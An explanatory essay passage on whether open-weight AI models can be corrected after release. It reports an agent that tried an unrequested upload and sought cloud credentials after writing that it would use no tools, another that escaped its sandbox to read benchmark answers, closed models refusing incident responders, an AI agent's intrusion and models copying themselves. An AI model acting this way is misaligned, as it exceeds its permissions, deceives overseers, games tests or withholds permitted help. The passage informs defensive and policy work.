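Still, Z.AI made these improvements itself, with its own data, training environments and expertise. Few outsiders could have done the same in two months. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced groups comparable to the original developer, and probably only the last would have managed it. But they also recognise that one capable group can publish its altered version for everyone else, so people who couldn't do the work themselves can still use the result.

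A test like OpenAI's, which trains the model further in a dangerous field to see how capable it becomes, might also have caught much of the danger. Z.AI later did roughly this with GLM-5.2. The objection is therefore weaker for the first few months after a release, when attackers will mostly use methods the developer could have tried, but much stronger for methods that nobody has invented yet.

Tse and colleagues recommend testing again whenever the training data, the training methods, a model's tools or the form of release changes substantially. By this advice, Z.AI should not have relied on its experience with GLM-5.2 to judge GLM-5.3. Retesting can help a company decide whether to publish its next model, but it can't help with weights that are already public.

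A released model can also become less dangerous over time. Attackers usually prefer the best model they can get, so hardly anyone has a reason to spend heavily on improving GLM-5.2 when GLM-5.3 is free. Software companies fix the flaws that today's models can exploit. GPT-2 worried its makers in 2019 but is of little use to a propagandist now. For many dangers, the risk from an open model is probably greatest while it is among the best available, and tests before release cover that period best.

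That is less reassuring for biology, because developing and distributing a vaccine takes far longer than the few days a browser company needs to send its users a fix. Dangerous biological knowledge in an old model could stay useful for many years while the tools around it improve. A developer of open weights therefore has good reason to filter such material out even if the present model can't do much with it in tests.

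## Can a released model be corrected without being withdrawn?

People who run a downloaded model can often correct it themselves by retraining it, installing a fixed version or restricting what it can access. They will do so only if they know about the fault and object to it. Someone who downloaded the model because of the fault will leave their copy unchanged.

### Misuse and misaligned behaviour

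People who misuse a model want its harmful behaviour, as did those who made sexual images of celebrities with models from Civitai. Such users have no reason to switch to a corrected version, and a public warning may even help them find the old one.

Misaligned behaviour is harmful behaviour that the operator (whoever runs the copy) didn't ask for and wouldn't want. For example, a model might delete files it was supposed to sort, or send them to a stranger. The operator has a reason to install a fix or switch to another model in such cases, so the maker may not need to be able to recall the model.

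The strength of that reason depends on who gets hurt. A company will probably act the same day if its model leaks its customers' records. It has much less to gain from stopping a model that does useful work for it but occasionally damages other people's websites. Operators may also disagree about what counts as a fault, as the users who declined newer Stable Diffusion versions did.

### The upload attempt in Cohere's test

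On 26 October 2026 the Canadian AI company Cohere reported misaligned behaviour in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open-weight model from Alibaba. The model had been on the Hugging Face Hub since 24 August and had over 3 million downloads. Cohere's *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model* describes a test in a sandbox with no internet access.

Cohere was running the model as an agent, meaning it could carry out commands on a computer as well as write text. The task came from CTI-REALM, a Microsoft benchmark of security analysts' work. The model had to write a rule to detect malware that downloads itself into a temporary folder and then runs.

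*Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the model instead listed the contents of the temporary folder, checked which file-transfer tools the machine had and read the network settings. It then tried to upload a short test string to an Alibaba Cloud storage address in Beijing. Just before this, it had written in its reasoning that it would use no tools.

The sandbox blocked the upload, and the string contained nothing secret. When Cohere reran the task, the model wrote a correct rule. Cohere put the rate of this behaviour at fewer than one call in 100,000, but a service handling 10 million agent steps a week could still produce up to 100 such calls in that time.

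To find out what had triggered the model's behavior, Cohere gave it the beginning of its own earlier work and an unfinished command, then had it complete the command hundreds of times. *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that 23% to 36% of completions targeted an address where cloud servers get their temporary access keys. Cohere interpreted this as an attempt to obtain credentials, though none were available in its sandbox. When Cohere added an option that saves a download to disk, the share of completions containing a web address rose from 4% to 92%.

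These percentages are weak evidence of how often the model would do this unprompted, because the test gave it the first half of a network command, which already calls for an address. The 64 addresses the model produced included Amazon and Microsoft ones as well as placeholders. Cohere said the original upload attempt happened without such help, but it published only one record of an attempt, and that record ends before the result.

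*Cohere's test caught an open source Qwen3.8 model trying to 'phone home'* (Franzen, 2026) reports that developers objected within hours. Many pointed out that Cohere sells competing models. It sells them particularly to governments, and the same post asked governments to say whether their restrictions on Chinese AI cover models running on their own machines.

The behaviour is most likely left over from training. Companies train agents in large numbers of practice environments, and if Alibaba's environments rewarded the model for saving files to Alibaba's storage, it could occasionally do the same elsewhere. Cohere said it couldn't tell whether the behaviour was left over from training or deliberate. Its co-founder Ivan Zhang told TechCrunch that Cohere's own models had also picked up odd behaviours. Bot Mutiny's *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Model Tried to Upload a File* (2026) reports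 that an initial sceptic who went through the records found strong evidence that the model invents suspicious addresses, but no evidence that Alibaba had planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour built in on purpose.

Alibaba might be able to settle the question, since it knows how it trained the model, but it hadn't answered VentureBeat or The Register by 27 October. In mid-November, *What Cohere's Qwen egress finding means for self-hosters* (Owen, 2026) still called any explanation a guess.

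### Finding, warning, fixing, installing

The case is useful even if the cause was innocent, because an operator would want to stop the uploads either way. Someone has to notice the behaviour first, and rare behaviour is hard to notice. If it occurs with probability p on each call, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent calls is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If the behavior occurs once in 100,000 calls, a tester who makes 10,000 calls has less than a 10% chance of seeing it. A 95% chance takes about 300,000 calls. Few small companies would test a free model that thoroughly, and Cohere noticed only because it was logging the commands its sandbox blocked. An operator who relied on the model's reasoning would have been misled, because they would have read that the model was about to use no tools.

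Large services call the model often enough to come across such behaviour by accident, but they may not be looking for it, and Alibaba can't search their logs.

Anybody can publish a warning about a released model, but there is no list of the people who need it. Cohere published its warning in a blog post, which Reuters and the technology press spread widely. A warning can also create a new problem. VentureBeat checked the storage address and found that it didn't exist, and Le Recul's *Qwen a tenté un envoi vers Pékin pendant un test de sécurité* (2026) points out that somebody else could claim it. Whoever did might receive uploads from copies whose operators had missed the news.

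Alibaba is the obvious company to issue corrected weights, because it has the training environments that may have caused the behaviour. But anyone with the weights and enough computing power could try to train the behaviour out and publish the result, perhaps as a small adapter. Like the original testers, they would need many calls to measure such a rare behaviour. To be 95% confident that the upload rate had fallen below one in 100,000 calls, they would need roughly 300,000 calls without an upload.

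A maker may also deny that the model needs fixing. In another test, Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi K3 escaped a sandbox and read a benchmark's answers on the code site GitHub. Callahan's *Kimi K3 Escaped Its Sandbox and Cheated the Benchmark* reports that the testing company, Frontier Security, blamed the model's lack of guardrails, while Britain's AI Security Institute blamed the company's test set-up. Both could be partly right. If the fault is in the set-up, each operator has to correct it separately.

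Installing new weights is up to the operator, and often up to intermediaries as well. Willison (2026), in *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next*, describes trying the model on a DGX Spark, a small desktop computer, two days after its release. At the usual two bytes per parameter, the model's 125 billion parameters would take up 250 gigabytes. Willison used smaller conversions made by Unsloth, of 72.5 and 78.9 gigabytes. If Alibaba replaced the original files, Unsloth would have to convert the new ones before a user who relies on its versions could install them.

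Some people would get the new weights without doing anything, because software that loads a model from its official Hub address usually fetches the latest files unless the operator has specified a version. Careful companies often do specify one to keep their product from changing unexpectedly, so they wouldn't get the correction automatically.

Operators can still act before new weights are available. Cornelißen advises them to block all of an agent's outgoing connections except those its task needs, block the address that provides cloud credentials, and log every attempted command. These measures would have stopped this upload whatever its cause, and they work with any model. People who chat with Qwen3.8-Flash-Next without giving it tools have no urgent problem.

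This corrects the fault without withdrawing the model, and for this fault it may be better than new weights because it doesn't require understanding what caused the behaviour. But it can't correct behaviour that uses a permitted connection, such as an agent putting a subtle flaw into code it was asked to write.

### How quickly people patched Heartbleed

Open-source software has long been corrected without being recalled. Maintainers publish a fixed version and a public advisory, and each user decides whether to update. Most of the internet depends on such software, even though companies run old copies for years. It is therefore reasonable to hope that open-weight models could be managed the same way.

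The prospects for correcting a released model without withdrawing it look fairly good when the fault is well publicised. In April 2014 the makers of OpenSSL, a free program that encrypts web traffic, announced a flaw called Heartbleed, which let strangers read parts of a server's memory, including passwords. They released a fix with the announcement. For *The Matter of Heartbleed*, Zakir Durumeric, Frank Li and colleagues (2014) scanned the internet repeatedly to see who had installed it.

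Two days after the announcement, 5.9% of all servers offering encrypted web pages were still vulnerable. The figure levelled off at 2.4% after about two weeks, despite worldwide news coverage. The researchers then emailed one group of operators whose systems were still vulnerable and compared them with a group they hadn't yet contacted. Over the next week or so, 39.5% of the operators they had emailed patched their systems, against 26.8% of the others.

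A personal warning therefore raised the patching rate by almost half, but most of the people who got one still hadn't patched. Heartbleed was close to a best case, because the fault was frightening, the fix was free and small, and hardly anybody wanted to keep the old version. People would probably be less motivated to fix a behaviour that appears once in 100,000 calls.

| Job | Heartbleed | The Qwen3.8 upload attempt |
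|---|---|---|
| Finding the fault | Read the code or probe a server | Run the model many times and log what it does |
| Warning users | A numbered advisory that security scanners recognise | A rival company's blog post and news reports |
| Making a fix | Change a few lines of code | Retrain the model, without knowing the cause |
| Checking the fix | Confirm that the server no longer leaks memory | Make hundreds of thousands of calls and hope the sample is representative |
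| Installing it | The server's operator | The operator, often after someone else has converted the new weights |

Correcting a model differs from patching software mainly because nobody can read weights as a programmer reads code. Heartbleed was a missing check on the length of a request, and once people had seen it they could agree on what was wrong. Willison notes that even with open weights, nobody can prove that a model won't put backdoors into the code it writes, and blames this on the secrecy of the training data. Publishing that data would help an investigator look for a cause, but wouldn't show which of several billion weights to change.

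A software patch also changes little besides the flaw it fixes, but retraining a model can change how it answers unrelated requests. A business therefore has to test its whole product again before it updates, which gives even a responsible operator a reason to wait.

Software patches work only if users cooperate with the developer. Someone misusing a model can refuse a patch, so the developer can't use one to add tamper resistance to that person's copy after release.

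### What outsiders can do with the weights

Cohere could investigate Qwen3.8-Flash-Next without Alibaba's permission. It ran the model in its own sandbox, wrote the beginnings of the model's answers and sampled as many continuations as it liked. Providers of hosted models often don't allow this. When developers asked for evidence, Cohere published its records and a script on Hugging Face, so sceptics could check its work instead of relying on a competitor's word.

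One advantage of open weights is that a rival's accusation is much easier to test, because the version in question stays available as evidence. The maker of a hosted model could quietly change it before anyone else looked.

Access doesn't ensure that people find a fault quickly, though. Heartbleed was in OpenSSL's public code for about two years before anyone reported it. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next was out for two months before the report from Cohere, which had a commercial interest in embarrassing Alibaba. Rivals may turn out to be good at finding faults in each other's models.

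Open weights can also help people defend against attacks. When an intruder broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, closed models refused to help the company analyse the attack. An investigator has to show the model the attacker's commands and ask what they do, which can look to a safety filter like a request for help with hacking. Hugging Face instead completed the analysis with the open-weight model GLM-5.2, and no provider could cut off its access partway through.

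According to onyxdigital's *when the defenders got locked out*, the intruder was an AI agent that had been given tasks from a family of hacking benchmarks. Hugging Face used another AI model to work out what the agent had done.

This is good evidence that badly judged refusals can hurt defenders when they most need help. It is weaker evidence for publishing weights to everyone, because the closed providers could have solved the problem by giving known security teams a less restricted version in advance. Small organisations that nobody had thought to approve would still be locked out, and they benefit most from open weights.

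### The marginal-risk test

Defenders of open models often ask what a particular release adds to the harm people could already do. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues turned this question into a test in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). The paper also lists the inability to take back access among the distinctive properties of open models.

The test has six steps:

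1. Say who would misuse the model, and how.
2. Establish how large the risk already is without open models, for instance from search engines or closed models.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters.
4. Show with evidence how much the open model adds to the risk that remains.
5. Ask how easily people could defend themselves against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

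Kapoor and colleagues found that much of the research they reviewed skipped some of the steps. For example, getting instructions for a dangerous virus out of a model shows little unless researchers also check whether the same instructions are on the web. The test doesn't always favour release. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open image models had substantially worsened the problem of sexual images made without consent, against which defences were poor, but that the added risk from automated searches for software flaws was low at the time.

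The test requires critics to say what harm they fear, and it stops people from blaming a model for things anyone could already do. Kilcher used a rough version of it when he challenged critics of GPT-4chan to name a harm that older models couldn't cause.

One reply is that small additions accumulate over a series of releases, as they can in developers' own tests. Step 2 allows for this if the assessor keeps the starting point fixed, say at the technology of 2022. But a developer has a reason to compare its model with last month's rival instead, because that makes the addition look smaller.

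Another reply is that risk assessments go out of date. The low score for cybersecurity was fair for the models of early 2024, but by September 2026 GLM-5.3 was producing working browser exploits about as often as the model Anthropic had held back from general release. A new assessment cannot undo the release of weights already published, so the test is better suited to reversible decisions.

Kapoor and colleagues want evidence of added harm before anyone restricts a model. Restrictions do have drawbacks, including for people like Hugging Face's investigators, and requiring such evidence seems right when people could repair the harm afterwards. But if the harm could kill very many people, waiting for evidence may mean waiting until it happens, so a developer should first have to give some evidence of safety.

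The test fits misaligned behaviour less well, because nobody involved is looking for a way to do harm. The equivalent question is what the operator would have run instead, and whether it would have behaved better. Nobody has answered this question for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. As Cornelißen notes, Cohere published no comparison with Llama, gpt-oss or DeepSeek under the same conditions, so the model may be no worse than its alternatives.

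### When one operator is enough

Voluntary correction always leaves a remainder, and some people fear that even a remainder of one could be disastrous. Whether this is right depends on how likely each remaining copy is to cause the disaster. Suppose m operators keep running a faulty model and each independently has a probability q of causing a catastrophe with it in a given year. The chance of at least one catastrophe that year is 1 − (1 − q)^m:

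| Chance per operator, q | 10,000 operators | 100 operators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | over 99.9% | 9.5% |
| 1 in 10 | almost certain | over 99.9% |

Persuading 99% of operators to stop cuts the danger about a hundredfold in the first row, which is well worth doing, but achieves almost nothing in the last. So "one is enough" amounts to a claim that q is high. No one has measured q for any existing model, and the claim is a forecast about more capable ones.

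The hundredfold cut is optimistic, though. The operators who remain are those who missed the warning, ignored it or wanted the behaviour, so q is likely to be higher among them than it was among all operators at the start.

The July attack on Hugging Face is solid evidence that one careless operator can give an AI agent an opening. The attacking agent found a service that a customer of the cloud company Modal had put on the internet without a password or any other check, so anyone could run code on it. The agent took complete control of that customer's sandbox and used it as a base for the rest of the campaign. Modal's chief technology officer said its own platform was not at fault, and Modal could hardly have prevented a customer's mistake. But Hugging Face could investigate and recover from the break-in, so the attack doesn't show that one operator could cause a catastrophe.

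A model that could copy itself would be a more basic problem, since all the remedies above assume that an operator can switch it off. There is some evidence that models can take the first step, which is to make a working copy. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University gave two open-weight models access to a computer and told each to copy itself. Meta's Llama 3.1 (70 billion parameters) succeeded in five of ten trials, and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 (72 billion) in nine of ten.

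The researchers had given the models the files, the tools and the instruction, and copying a file to the same machine is easy. A model that spread against people's wishes would also have to get into other computers with enough memory, stay unnoticed, and keep doing both as owners removed its copies. Models have become much better at hacking since 2024, and the agent in the Hugging Face attack took over somebody else's sandbox. A model would not need to want to survive, because an operator could tell it to spread. Still, a model that keeps itself running for long without any operator's consent remains a forecast. Cohere's test provides no evidence for it, because Qwen3.8-Flash-Next tried to upload a test string, not its weights.

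No one can currently confirm when every copy of an open-weight model has stopped running. Durumeric and colleagues could count the servers still exposed to Heartbleed because a vulnerable server responds in a recognizable way to a test request that anyone can send. A model on a private machine receives no such requests. If Alibaba published a perfect fix tomorrow and every operator it could reach installed it, the company still couldn't tell a deleted copy from one left on an offline disk.
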